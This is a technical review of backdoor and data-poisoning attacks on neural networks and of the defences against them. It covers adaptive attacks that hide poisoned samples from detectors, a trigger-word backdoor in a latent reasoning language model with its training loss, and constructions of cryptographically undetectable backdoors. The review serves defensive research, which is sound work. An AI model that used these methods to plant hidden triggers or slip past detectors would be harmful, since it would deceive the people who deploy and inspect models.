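Attackers can read about a defence before they choose an attack, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Going from step 1 to step 2 would be reasonable if attacks were instead a natural phenomenon that researchers could sample.

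Adaptive attacks refute step 2, some more directly than others. Tran and colleagues were writing about networks that the victim trains. Tan and Shokri changed the training itself, so their attack doesn't contradict a claim about ordinary training. The attacks by Qi and colleagues do contradict it, because the victim trains normally. Even these attacks leave some difference between the groups, so they refute only the claim that the separation is always large enough for existing defences to use, and step 3 depends on that claim.

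The mathematical result behind spectral signatures still holds, because it assumes a large enough gap between the representations of clean and poisoned examples, and an adaptive attack doesn't meet that condition.

These defences also still work against attackers who don't try to evade them, at least on some datasets. When Qi and colleagues used only 50 poisoned samples in an ordinary Blend attack on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed 84.0% of them, and retraining lowered the ASR from 69.7% to 8.7%. Nobody knows how many real attackers would make no attempt at evasion. Qi and colleagues published their code, so evading these defences no longer takes much expertise.

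### Three meanings of "undetected"

When a paper reports that a backdoor is undetected or indistinguishable, it may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One detector fails | The detector misses this attack but catches a plain version of it | The detector finds the poisoned samples |
| No simple separator exists | Simple classifiers trained with the true labels do no better than chance on new samples | A flat boundary separates new samples better than chance |
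| No test could tell the groups apart | A proof that the two distributions are identical | Any test that beats chance on new samples |

If no test could tell clean and poisoned samples apart, then no simple separator would exist and particular detectors would fail, but the failure of those detectors doesn't prove either of the broader claims. Most of the published evidence concerns only the failure of particular detectors. Qi and colleagues' attacks evaded four filters, yet a linear boundary fitted with the true labels still showed a difference between the samples, which is some evidence that a simple separator exists.

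Experiments cannot show that every possible test would fail, because an untried test might succeed. For an all-to-one attack with a high ASR, the total variation limit means this claim could be true only within the target class, and it has not been shown there for any of the attacks described so far.

Many papers support their claims of concealment with a two-dimensional plot in which clean and poisoned representations overlap, but such a plot leaves out most of the representation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean representations have variances of 100 and 50 in their two main directions. In a third direction, each group has a variance of 1, and the group means are 6 apart. If 5% of the samples are poisoned, the total variance in the third direction is only 2.71, so a plot of the two main directions omits it. The groups can overlap completely in that plot, yet a threshold halfway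 between their means in the third direction would classify about 99.9% of each group correctly.

A clear gap between the groups in a plot of two fixed directions shows that they differ, but overlap shows only that there is no obvious gap in those two directions. t-SNE plots are even harder to interpret, because the method tries to keep close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. In Qi and colleagues' t-SNE plots, the poisoned samples of both adaptive attacks are mixed with the clean ones, even though the linear boundary revealed a difference.

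The choice of experiment to plot also matters. Tan and Shokri's plots of overlapping groups come from VGG on CIFAR-10, where clustering did worst. Tan and Shokri show no such plot for VGG on traffic signs, where clustering still separated the groups fairly well.

### A separator that the defender cannot find

A detector can fail even when a simple separator between triggered and clean samples exists, because finding it may require knowing which samples carry the trigger. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) reports an extreme case in latent reasoning models, which are language models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. One of them, COCONUT, is built on the small language model GPT-2 and feeds its hidden state back in as the next input.

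The attacker controls training and replaces the input vector of one trigger word, "cf", with a learned vector φ. The loss is

L = 3 · L_clean + L_triggered + 0.01 · ‖φ − e‖²,

where e is the word's original vector. The last term keeps φ close to it. On true-or-false logic problems, the ASR was 100% and the clean accuracy was 99.5%.

Parekh tried five defences: adding noise and taking a majority vote, forcing some reasoning steps into words, removing a suspect direction from the vectors, pruning neurons, and activation clustering. None of them lowered the attack success rate much without a similar loss of accuracy.

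The detection results are AUCs. The AUC is the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher score than a random clean one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Activation clustering scored 0.555. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden vectors with the true labels, scored 1.0.

Parekh then trained the model to bring triggered and clean vectors closer together. The distance between them fell from 25.4 to 1.6, but the probe still scored 1.0. Even when the defence used the labels to find a suspect direction and removed it, the ASR stayed at 100%.

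The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the paper does not report whether the probe was tested on new examples. The measurements use 200 validation questions. If the probe received a clean and a triggered version of each, it had 400 vectors of 768 numbers. A flat boundary can almost always separate so few points in so many dimensions, even with random labels. The paper also reports no probe result for a clean model, where a probe might still separate the inputs by detecting the word "cf".

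Another test suggests that the separation is real in the original attack. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses vectors and rebuilds them, and flags the ones rebuilt badly. Its AUC reached up to 0.985 on the backdoored model and was about 0.50 on a clean one. For the versions trained to hide the backdoor, however, the paper reports only the probe's results, so it's unclear whether the concealment failed.

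The defender may also have been in a stronger position than the paper suggests. On a larger model with 3 billion parameters, two methods that use no labels had AUCs of 0.001 and 0.086. These are far below the chance level of 0.5, although Parekh calls them near chance. An AUC of 0.001 means nearly every triggered input scored lower than nearly every clean one. Reversing the scores would raise the two AUCs to 0.999 and 0.914.

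The method that scored 0.001 measures distance from the centre of the data, so the triggered inputs were probably unusually close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues' latent penalty could create the same weakness in images. A defender who checked for unusually small distances as well as large ones might have found the triggered inputs.

Parekh also proves that a working backdoor must leave a detectable trace, but only in the sense that at least one triggered vector can be separated from one clean vector. The triggered and clean groups could still match as a whole. For instance, if the trigger swaps "true" and "false", the vectors for triggered "true" questions could match those for clean "false" questions, and vice versa.

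### Whose network does the filter inspect?

A latent penalty does not directly affect a new network that a defender trains on the poisoned data, so whether the penalty protects the attacker depends on which network the defender inspects.

| What the defender does | Network inspected | Can the latent penalty help the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new network on suspect data and filters the data with it | The defender's | Not directly |
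| Filters suspect data with a network from the attacker | The attacker's | Yes |
| Prunes or scans a downloaded network | The attacker's | Yes |
| Screens inputs while a downloaded network is in use | The attacker's | Yes |

Tan and Shokri filtered the data with the attacker's network, as a defender might do to save time. But Tran and colleagues' published defence begins by training a new network on the suspect data.

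In Tan and Shokri's baseline, which used ordinary training on data poisoned in the same way, spectral signatures removed nearly all the poisoned samples. This indicates what a defender would find by following the published procedure. The experiments therefore show that a latent penalty can hide poisoned samples in the attacker's network, but not that the poisoned data would survive the defence as published.

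The high attack success rate after filtering doesn't change this. The retrained networks contained the backdoor because the attacker's network caused the filter to miss much of the poison in the data. The defender could run the filter again on a retrained network, which was presumably trained without the latent penalty. Tan and Shokri do not report trying this.

A second pass would probably work on CIFAR-10. According to the published counts, poisoned images made up 36% of those left in the target class with DenseNet and 27% with VGG, close to the original 31%. On traffic signs, the first pass removed so many clean images that at least four-fifths of those left were poisoned. A filter designed to find a poisoned minority could fail there, so the defender would do better to start again with the full dataset.

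Xia and colleagues' tests of the MMD penalty and Doan and colleagues' tests of Wasserstein Backdoor have the same limit, because they also used networks that the attacker had trained. Their results are more relevant to a customer who screens inputs to a downloaded model.

Evidence about networks that the defender trains is scarce. Qi and colleagues ran WaNet and two other attacks, one using reflections as triggers and the other wave patterns, by poisoning only the training data. They had to poison 2% of it, and their plots showed clear separation. This evidence is indirect because none of these attacks has a latent penalty. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* provides more direct evidence because it tests an attack with such a penalty. That attack failed, but the defender's special training method may be the reason.

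Trigger generators are a possible exception. Wasserstein Backdoor trains its generator to reduce the latent gap between clean and triggered images, so part of the concealment is in the triggered images and might carry over to a new network. Marksman's triggers transferred to new classifiers, but a high ASR there doesn't show that the representations matched. Training an ordinary network on images from Wasserstein Backdoor and running the filters on it would directly test whether the concealment carries over, and would take fairly little compute.

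### What 183 defence papers tested

*SoK* provides evidence of how common weak evaluations are by reviewing 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 58% tested an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This contradicts the statement in its introduction that such tests are almost never done. However, the count records only whether a paper included an adaptive attacker, so a token attempt counts as much as a serious one.

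The other tests were also narrow. More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers used one to five attacks. BadNets and Blend were the most common, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021. Only nine papers reported how well the attacks were hidden.

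Testing against more attacks of the same type doesn't solve this problem. BadNets, Blend and TaCT all leave a gap between poisoned and clean inputs in the hidden layers, so testing a filter on all three largely repeats the same test. *SoK* recommends choosing attacks that hide in different places, such as the pixels, the hidden layers or the weights. Its examples are Adaptive-Blend, which hides in the hidden layers but not in the image, and WaNet, which does the reverse.

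The review team also ran more than 3,000 experiments, covering 15 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. Defences that worked on one dataset often did not work on another. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which selects clean data before training, kept the ASR at 1% or less with a reasonable clean accuracy of about 66–80%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Metasift reduced average clean accuracy to 9–13%.

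The team also repeated a BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, and for more than half of the defences the ASR varied widely between runs. A single run could therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it usually is.

The spectral signatures defence did badly on CIFAR-100 even against attacks not designed to evade it. After the defence, the attack success rate averaged 41.4% across attacks and networks when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and 95.3% when 20% was. This seems to undermine even the claim that the method protects against such attacks.

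However, CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. At a poisoning rate of 5%, an attack that relabels all its samples as one class adds about 2,500 poisoned images to fewer than 500 clean ones. The spectral signatures defence is designed to detect a poisoned minority, and Tran and colleagues' proof requires the poisoned share to be below half. Of the four rates tested, only 0.5% is clearly below that limit, with about a third of the class poisoned. The 41.4% at that rate is therefore the fairest of these figures, though it is still a poor result.

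The team used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this may have underestimated some defences. None of their five attacks has a latent penalty or uses regularisation samples, and they did not tailor the attacks to each defence. Their experiments therefore show how much defences depend on the dataset and the network, but provide little evidence about adaptive attackers.

*SoK* recommends that every defence paper test an adaptive attacker, but also simple attacks, because a defence that stops a difficult attack may miss an easy one. One clustering defence left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Other recommendations are to:

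- repeat experiments and report how much the results vary;
- measure what the defence does to a clean model;
- spend equal effort on tuning every defence in a comparison;
- maintain a public list of baseline results, so that each team doesn't have to repeat them.

### Holding attack papers to the same standard

Attack papers can also generalise too far, from a few detectors to all of them. Tan and Shokri concluded that "all existing detection algorithms fail" against their attack after testing three defences from 2018 and 2019. They mentioned fine-pruning and methods that screen the input image, but tested neither.

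An attack can also be said to evade a defence only if the defence works against a plain version of the attack. In Qi and colleagues' extra tests, fine-pruning was ineffective even against BadNets, which kept an ASR of 88.9%, compared with 99.5% for Adaptive-Patch. Neural attention distillation, by contrast, reduced the ASR to 9.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 19.5% for Adaptive-Patch, although clean accuracy fell by about ten percentage points.

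Most attack papers also test fixed defences, so the attacker can adapt to the defence but the defender can't respond. In practice, the defender often can, because an attacker cannot change a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model once the victim has a copy. The victim can check that copy with any defence published later, including ones the attacker had no chance to test against. The attacker can then adjust only the trigger, making it fainter or stronger when using the backdoor, as long as the network still responds to it.

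## Do defences built since then still detect these attacks?

Newer defences catch several of the attacks that got past older filters, including Adaptive-Blend, the poison-only attack by Qi and colleagues. But most tests of these defences reuse attacks designed to beat earlier ones. Adaptive-Blend targets filters such as activation clustering and SPECTRE, so stopping it doesn't show that a new defence would stop an attacker who knows how that defence works.

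### Following an input through every layer

The filters that Qi and colleagues tested examine a single layer, while topological evolution dynamics (TED) follows an input through many. At each layer, TED ranks how close the input's activations are to those of samples from the class the network finally predicts. A clean speed-limit sign should stay fairly close to other speed-limit signs throughout, while a stamped stop sign starts out among the stop signs and moves to the speed-limit signs in later layers. TED flags inputs whose list of ranks looks unusual.

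*TED-LaST* reports that TED fails against Adaptive-Blend and its companion attack, Adaptive-Patch. Their poisoned samples change only slightly from layer to layer, and TED weights every layer equally, so the few informative layers have little effect on the result. TED-LaST uses class labels to track how far an input travels from its original class to the predicted one, and gives more weight to layers where the classes form clearer groups.

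The paper reports precision above 90% and an F1 score above 85% against both attacks, and against stronger versions in which the target label also varies. The tests cover CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and 100 classes of ImageNet. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that carry a trigger, so it depends on how common triggers are in the test. At exactly 90% precision and an F1 of 85%, the detector would catch about 80% of triggered inputs. If half the test inputs carried a trigger, it would also flag about 9% of clean ones. If only one input in 1,000 carried a trigger, the same error rates would produce roughly 110 false alarms for every triggered input detected.

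The stronger attacks also don't target the new method very directly. Their training objective is the sum of standard classification losses on clean images, triggered images with correct labels and triggered images with false labels. No term rewards a triggered image for following an ordinary path through the layers. An attacker who controls training could add such a term, much as Xia and colleagues penalised three layers at once.

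### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

BARBIE, a detector by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, needs no images, so it suits a customer who has downloaded a model and has no poisoned dataset to filter. For each label, it works backwards from the network's output to find two sets of latent representations. One set reflects how a normal model behaves, and the other exaggerates whatever is abnormal in a backdoored one. BARBIE then calculates a relative competition score, which describes how strongly the representations dominate the output.

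This measure does not depend on the distances between clean and triggered samples that a latent penalty reduces. Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models and 14 types of attack, including attacks designed to hide latent separation. Its average detection rate for backdoored models was 11.48% higher than that of seven other detectors on clean-label attacks and 43.17% higher on attacks that give each image its own trigger. It also raised fewer false alarms.

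We can't tell from these gains how many backdoored models BARBIE misses, because an increase of 43 percentage points could take a detector from 20% to 63% or from 55% to 98%. Backdoored models would be hardest for BARBIE to detect if the attacker trained them to keep their relative competition scores normal, rather than to hide from clustering.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* assumes a defender who has the finished model and a few clean images of every class. Many detectors search for an input that produces an extreme score for each class, then flag a class with an unusually extreme score as the likely target. A class with very distinctive natural features can also score highly, which causes false alarms on clean models and can hide the real target class in a backdoored one.

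The paper explains its remedy with a linear classifier. The highest score that an input of length 1 can reach for class k is the length of the weight vector w_k. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary class has a weight vector of length 10. The target class has a natural part of length 6 and a backdoor part b of length 4, at right angles to it. Its total length is

√(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2,

so the detector would suspect the wrong class. The remedy restricts the search to directions at right angles to the class's own clean features. The ordinary class then scores 0, while the target class still scores 4.

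Real networks do not divide their features so neatly. The defender uses the clean images to learn which activations each class depends on, and penalises the search for producing similar ones. Existing detectors, including *Neural Cleanse* and MMBD, can add this penalty to their search.

The argument depends on part of the backdoor lying outside the space of the target class's clean features. If a latent penalty makes triggered representations match those of clean target images, b shrinks towards zero and the detector has no signal to detect. This may be why MMBD with this improvement caught only four of the ten models trained with Tan and Shokri's discriminator, although plain MMBD caught none.

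The paper also tests an attack designed to defeat the new detector and reports "promising detection results". The paper's other new attack gives the target label to triggered images from some classes and keeps the correct labels on triggered images from the rest. This attack closely resembles TaCT, from 2019, and was not designed to defeat the new detector.

### Training the network so that the groups separate again

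A defender who trains on suspect data can change the training itself. Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *LS2*, do this with label smoothing, which replaces a label of "100% speed limit" with a softer one. For K classes and a smoothing rate α, the labelled class gets a target probability of 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. The loss is then lowest when the labelled class outscores each of the others by

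ln( (1 − α + α/K) / (α/K) ).

With ten classes, this gap is about 4.5 for a smoothing rate of α = 0.1 and 1.7 for α = 0.7. The last layer computes its scores from the latent representation, so samples with different smoothing rates need different representations. Peng and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by randomly splitting each class in half and using one rate for each half. In a two-dimensional plot, each class formed two visible groups.

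LS2 chooses a smoothing rate for each sample, because smoothing every sample equally would push clean and poisoned samples of a class in the same direction and so would not help. The defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned, so LS2 bases the rate on how quickly the network learns each one, measured by how far the score for the given label exceeds the highest score for any other label during training. The faster the network learns a sample, the higher its rate. Peng and colleagues found that poisoned samples were either unusually easy or unusually hard to learn. Hard ones are to be expected with Adaptive-Blend, since some of its triggered images keep their correct labels and contradict the others.

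The defender then runs an existing filter on the new representations. Against adaptive attacks, LS2 raised the filters' removal rate for poisoned samples by an average of 48.67% on CIFAR-10 and 55.68% on German traffic signs. In Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the four filters removed only about 4% of the payload samples on average. If the gains are percentage points and the starting level was similar, about half of the poisoned samples would remain. That could be enough for a backdoor to keep working, although the average may combine filters that worked almost perfectly with others that failed.

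Peng and colleagues consider only attackers who poison data and explicitly exclude those who alter the training. They tested LS2 against Qi and colleagues' two attacks, which predate it, and against one they designed with LS2's strategy in mind. To evade LS2, an attacker would need poisoned samples that the network learns at about the same speed as clean ones.

### Measuring a sample's effect on the weights

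Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, leave the representations alone and look at each training sample's influence on the network's parameters. The last layer gives a simple illustration. For a sample with representation h, the gradient of the classification loss for the weights of class c is

(p_c − y_c) · h,

where p_c is the predicted probability of that class and y_c is 1 for the sample's label and 0 otherwise.

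Suppose the network gives a clean speed-limit sign a 1% probability of being a stop sign, and gives a poisoned stop sign, also labelled "speed limit", a 50% probability. The poisoned sample then affects the "stop" weights about 50 times as strongly, even if the two representations have similar lengths. Adaptive-Blend tends to produce such uncertain predictions, so it may be easy to detect with a measure based on influence. The difference would shrink if the network memorised the false labels.

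Over three datasets and eight attacks, the average attack success rate after a defence was 3.8% with influence and 47.2% with ordinary representations. The lower average can still include an attack that the defence failed to stop, since reducing seven attacks to zero and leaving the eighth at 30% would give about the same figure.

The silhouette score rose by 122% on average. An increase of that size would raise Adaptive-Blend's score in Qi and colleagues' test from 0.107 to about 0.24, still slightly below ordinary Blend's 0.26. The attacks tested targeted the older kind of separation. An attacker who expected this defence would also try to give poisoned samples a normal influence.

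### Trapping the backdoor in a branch that the defender deletes

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* proposes TR, which adds a second, much shallower branch that runs from the image straight to the classifier. A shallow branch learns a simple trigger faster than it learns to recognise an object such as a horse. Extra loss terms push the two branches towards different features and different predictions. After training, the defender deletes the shallow branch, which should remove most of the backdoor. The defender needs no clean images and does not have to know whether the data is poisoned.

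The shortcut also learns some easy clean images, and deleting it could lower the network's accuracy. TR therefore gives more weight to whichever branch is less certain. If E_main and E_short are the entropies of the two predictions, which are high when a branch is uncertain, the main branch gets the weight

w_main = E_main / (E_main + E_short).

With entropies of 1.2 and 0.1, this is 0.92, so the main branch still has to learn an image that the shortcut has already learned. For a poisoned image, the same rule would teach the main branch the backdoor, but the loss terms that require different answers counteract this. In the paper's worked example, the main branch ends up giving almost all its probability to a class that is neither the target nor the correct one. A low ASR therefore shows that triggered images rarely get the attacker's chosen label, but the network may still misclassify them.

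With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, TR reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.54% to 0.44% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. It also lowered the accuracy of a smaller network trained on unpoisoned data, from 91.19% to 90.37%. Training took 1,332 seconds with TR and 1,052 without it.

The size of the shortcut can matter a great deal. WaNet's ASR on the smaller network was 1.33% with two blocks of layers, but 81.71% with one and 80.41% with three. TR's rule selects two blocks for this network, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR to check that choice. The ten attacks tested don't include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, and the lowest poisoning rate was 1%, more than three times the share of payload samples in Qi and colleagues' main experiments.

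The August 2026 paper also tests three attacks aimed at TR. The attacker knows the defence, the network design and the clean dataset, but cannot interfere with the victim's training. For each poisoned image, the attacker uses a substitute network to find a change of at most 8 levels out of 255 per pixel value. The table gives clean accuracy first and ASR second.

| What the attacker tries to do | Without TR | With TR |
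|---|---|---|
| Make predictions on triggered images uncertain, so that they are slow to learn | 88.23% / 99.99% | 94.49% / 0% |
| Stop the shortcut from learning the trigger | 81.04% / 99.84% | 94.16% / 0.01% |
| Make triggered features resemble clean ones | 75.58% / 80.84% | 90.03% / 1.90% |

The third attack is the closest to a latent penalty. Like DEFEAT, it rewards similarity between a triggered image and its own clean original, rather than similarity to clean images of the target class. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 75.58%, about 15 points below what the same network reached under ordinary attacks, so an owner might have rejected it without looking for a backdoor.

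Another weakness of the comparison is that the attacker optimised the triggers over only ten epochs, whereas the paper's standard training with TR lasts 200. This difference may explain why accuracy rose so much. The paper attributes the lower ASR to the concealment's poor transfer, but it gives no result for an ordinary network trained from scratch on the same poisoned images without TR. If the ASR also fell to about 2% there, the attack would have failed without any defence. Although the attacker adapted to TR in these tests, the results may reflect the triggers' poor transfer more than TR's strength.

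### Asking a model that the attacker did not train

A poisoned stop sign with the label "speed limit" still looks like a stop sign, however well the victim's network hides it. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* exploits this with CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text. The defender has a poisoned dataset and no trusted images, but can ask CLIP how well each label fits. The score is

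−ln p(label | image).

If CLIP assigns the label "speed limit" a probability of 1% for the poisoned sign, the score is 4.6. If it assigns that label 80% for a genuine speed-limit sign, the score is 0.22.

CLIP can't catch clean-label attacks this way because their labels are correct. The defender therefore also trains a network on the suspect data for five epochs and looks for images with unusually low loss, since a trigger makes a label easy to learn. The method flags the 10% of images with the highest CLIP scores and the 10% with the lowest loss.

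The defence always flags at least a tenth of the data, even when nothing is poisoned. At the 5% poisoning rate used in most of the tests, at least half of the flagged images are clean. With Adaptive-Blend's 150 payload samples in 50,000 images, at least 97% of the flagged images would be clean. These false alarms do less harm than they would in a filter that deletes everything it flags. The defender retrains the suspect network on images that pass both checks, makes it unlearn the labels of the flagged ones, and uses CLIP's predictions as a guide.

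Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. But the defence depends on CLIP being able to recognise what the images show. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP was right only 13.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and the ASR of BPP, an attack whose trigger is reduced colour depth, stayed at 100%.

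The paper's adaptive tests use two attacks that might confuse one of the two checks. One randomly hides parts of a striped trigger, a technique from Qi and colleagues, and the other mixes features of two classes and labels the result as a third. After the defence, their ASRs were at most 2.4% and 1.2%, respectively. Both attacks reuse existing designs. Neither alters images until CLIP accepts the false label or selects images that CLIP already confuses with the target class, though an attacker could do either because CLIP is public.

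### Comparing the work of several training providers

CLIP helps a defender who has the data, but a customer who outsources training may never see the data the provider actually used. The method by Jia and colleagues divides training into short stretches and randomly sends some of them to several cloud providers. The providers start from the same weights and follow the same instructions, and the customer measures the distances between the models they return. Models from honest providers differ slightly because training involves randomness, but they should form a group. A provider who also trains a backdoor is solving an additional task, so its model should fall outside that group.

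A latent penalty makes triggered and clean inputs look alike inside one network, but it doesn't make the network's weight updates resemble those of honest providers, and may make them differ more. Tests of the method include two versions of Wasserstein Backdoor, which matches hidden representations, as well as Adaptive-Blend, WaNet and attacks on language models. When half of the providers were malicious and each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. That figure doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag an honest one.

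Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the whole detection method, and report that it remained effective. This is a stronger test than reusing Adaptive-Blend. Colluding providers could still evade the method by returning matching backdoored models.

The protection also depends on how much of the training the customer repeats. Suppose the customer checks a random 10% of the stretches and always notices cheating in a checked one. A provider who cheats in 20 stretches has about a 12% chance of escaping every check, but one who needs to cheat in only five has a 59% chance. With three providers, checking 10% of the training adds about 20% to the total computation, and checking all of it would triple the computation.

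### What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

All these defences look for some trace of the attack. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoored models have no trace that an efficient algorithm could find. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues summarise these results and try to extend them to modern networks.

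| Model | What the observer can do | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier with a hidden signature check | Submit inputs and see outputs | Proved under cryptographic assumptions |
| A network with one hidden layer of random weights | See all the weights and the training data | Proved if a problem called sparse PCA is hard |
| ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer image classifiers | See the weights, but not train a clean model for comparison | Conjectured, with experiments on attack success and several defences |

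The first construction adds a circuit that checks digital signatures. The backdoor activates only when part of the input forms a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. An observer who can only submit inputs will practically never find one that activates it, but anyone who reads the weights can see the circuit.

The second construction hides the backdoor in the weights themselves. An honest network draws each hidden neuron's weight vector from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The attacker uses the covariance matrix

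I + θ · ν νᵀ,

which raises the variance to 1 + θ along a secret direction ν of length 1. Only a few entries of ν differ from zero. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding a multiple of ν to the input.

Finding ν resembles the search in spectral signatures for a direction with unusual variance, but random variation in the weights hides the extra variance from a simple search. The defender would have to look specifically for directions with few non-zero entries. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 positions out of 1,000, and researchers conjecture that no efficient shortcut exists for suitable settings. The proof depends on this conjecture and still allows the observer a small advantage over guessing, which is larger than cryptographers normally accept.

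The hidden layer in this proof is random and never trained, so the result does not cover the image classifiers in the attacks described so far. Eggen and colleagues report that another 2026 preprint, by Choudhary and colleagues, claims a proof for pre-trained image classifiers. They object that this proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model after random noise has been added to its weights, rather than with the original clean model.

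### The extension to trained networks

Eggen and colleagues start from the fact that any network that distinguishes two classes must have a latent direction that separates them. Their attacker controls training and proceeds as follows:

1. Add a layer just before the output and train the network normally.
2. Fit a flat boundary between the source and target classes in that layer, and keep only the largest entries of the direction perpendicular to it. This is ν.
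3. Multiply the layer's weights by a matrix that increases their variance along ν.
4. Merge the layer into the output layer, which restores the original architecture.
5. Search for a change to the input that moves its representation along ν.

They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows five of the 16 combinations. Its middle columns show how often the same triggered images produced the target label in a clean model and in a backdoored one.

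| Network and dataset | Source → target | Clean model | Backdoored model | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 94% → 91% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Deer → horse | 64% | 90% | 94% → 89% |
| ResNet-18, tissue images | Background → debris | 53% | 85% | 93% → 84% |
| Vision Transformer, blood cells | Basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% |
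| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Car → truck | 91% | 95% | 95% → 94% |

The backdoor clearly matters in the blood-cell example, but in the last row the trigger already works on the clean model as an adversarial example. There the backdoor adds only four points, with uncertainty of about the same size. Clean accuracy fell by as much as nine percentage points with ResNet-18, although the paper calls the loss negligible.

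*Neural Cleanse* did not detect the backdoor in any of the 16 combinations. Pruning, limiting the size of the weights and adding noise to them usually left the ASR high, though it fell to 35% in one case and 44% in another. The tests did not include SPECTRE, TED-LaST, BARBIE or replicated training. They therefore measure resistance to particular defences, which is much weaker than undetectability.

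Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for trained networks, and the original argument does not carry over easily. In the random network, detection is hard because the observer does not know the secret direction. In the new attack, ν comes from a boundary between two classes, and they assume a strong observer can estimate it. Measuring the variance along a known direction takes very little computation. Detection is still statistically difficult because trained weights naturally vary more in some directions than others, and the observer has no clean model to show how much variation is normal.

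They therefore limit the conjecture to customers who cannot train a clean model themselves. It does not cover a customer who compares several providers' work, as Jia and colleagues propose, because that customer would have a clean model for comparison.

The conjecture also concerns only the weights, and Eggen and colleagues state that it does not cover the trigger. A defender might therefore still notice a triggered input, even if nobody could tell the backdoored model from a clean one.
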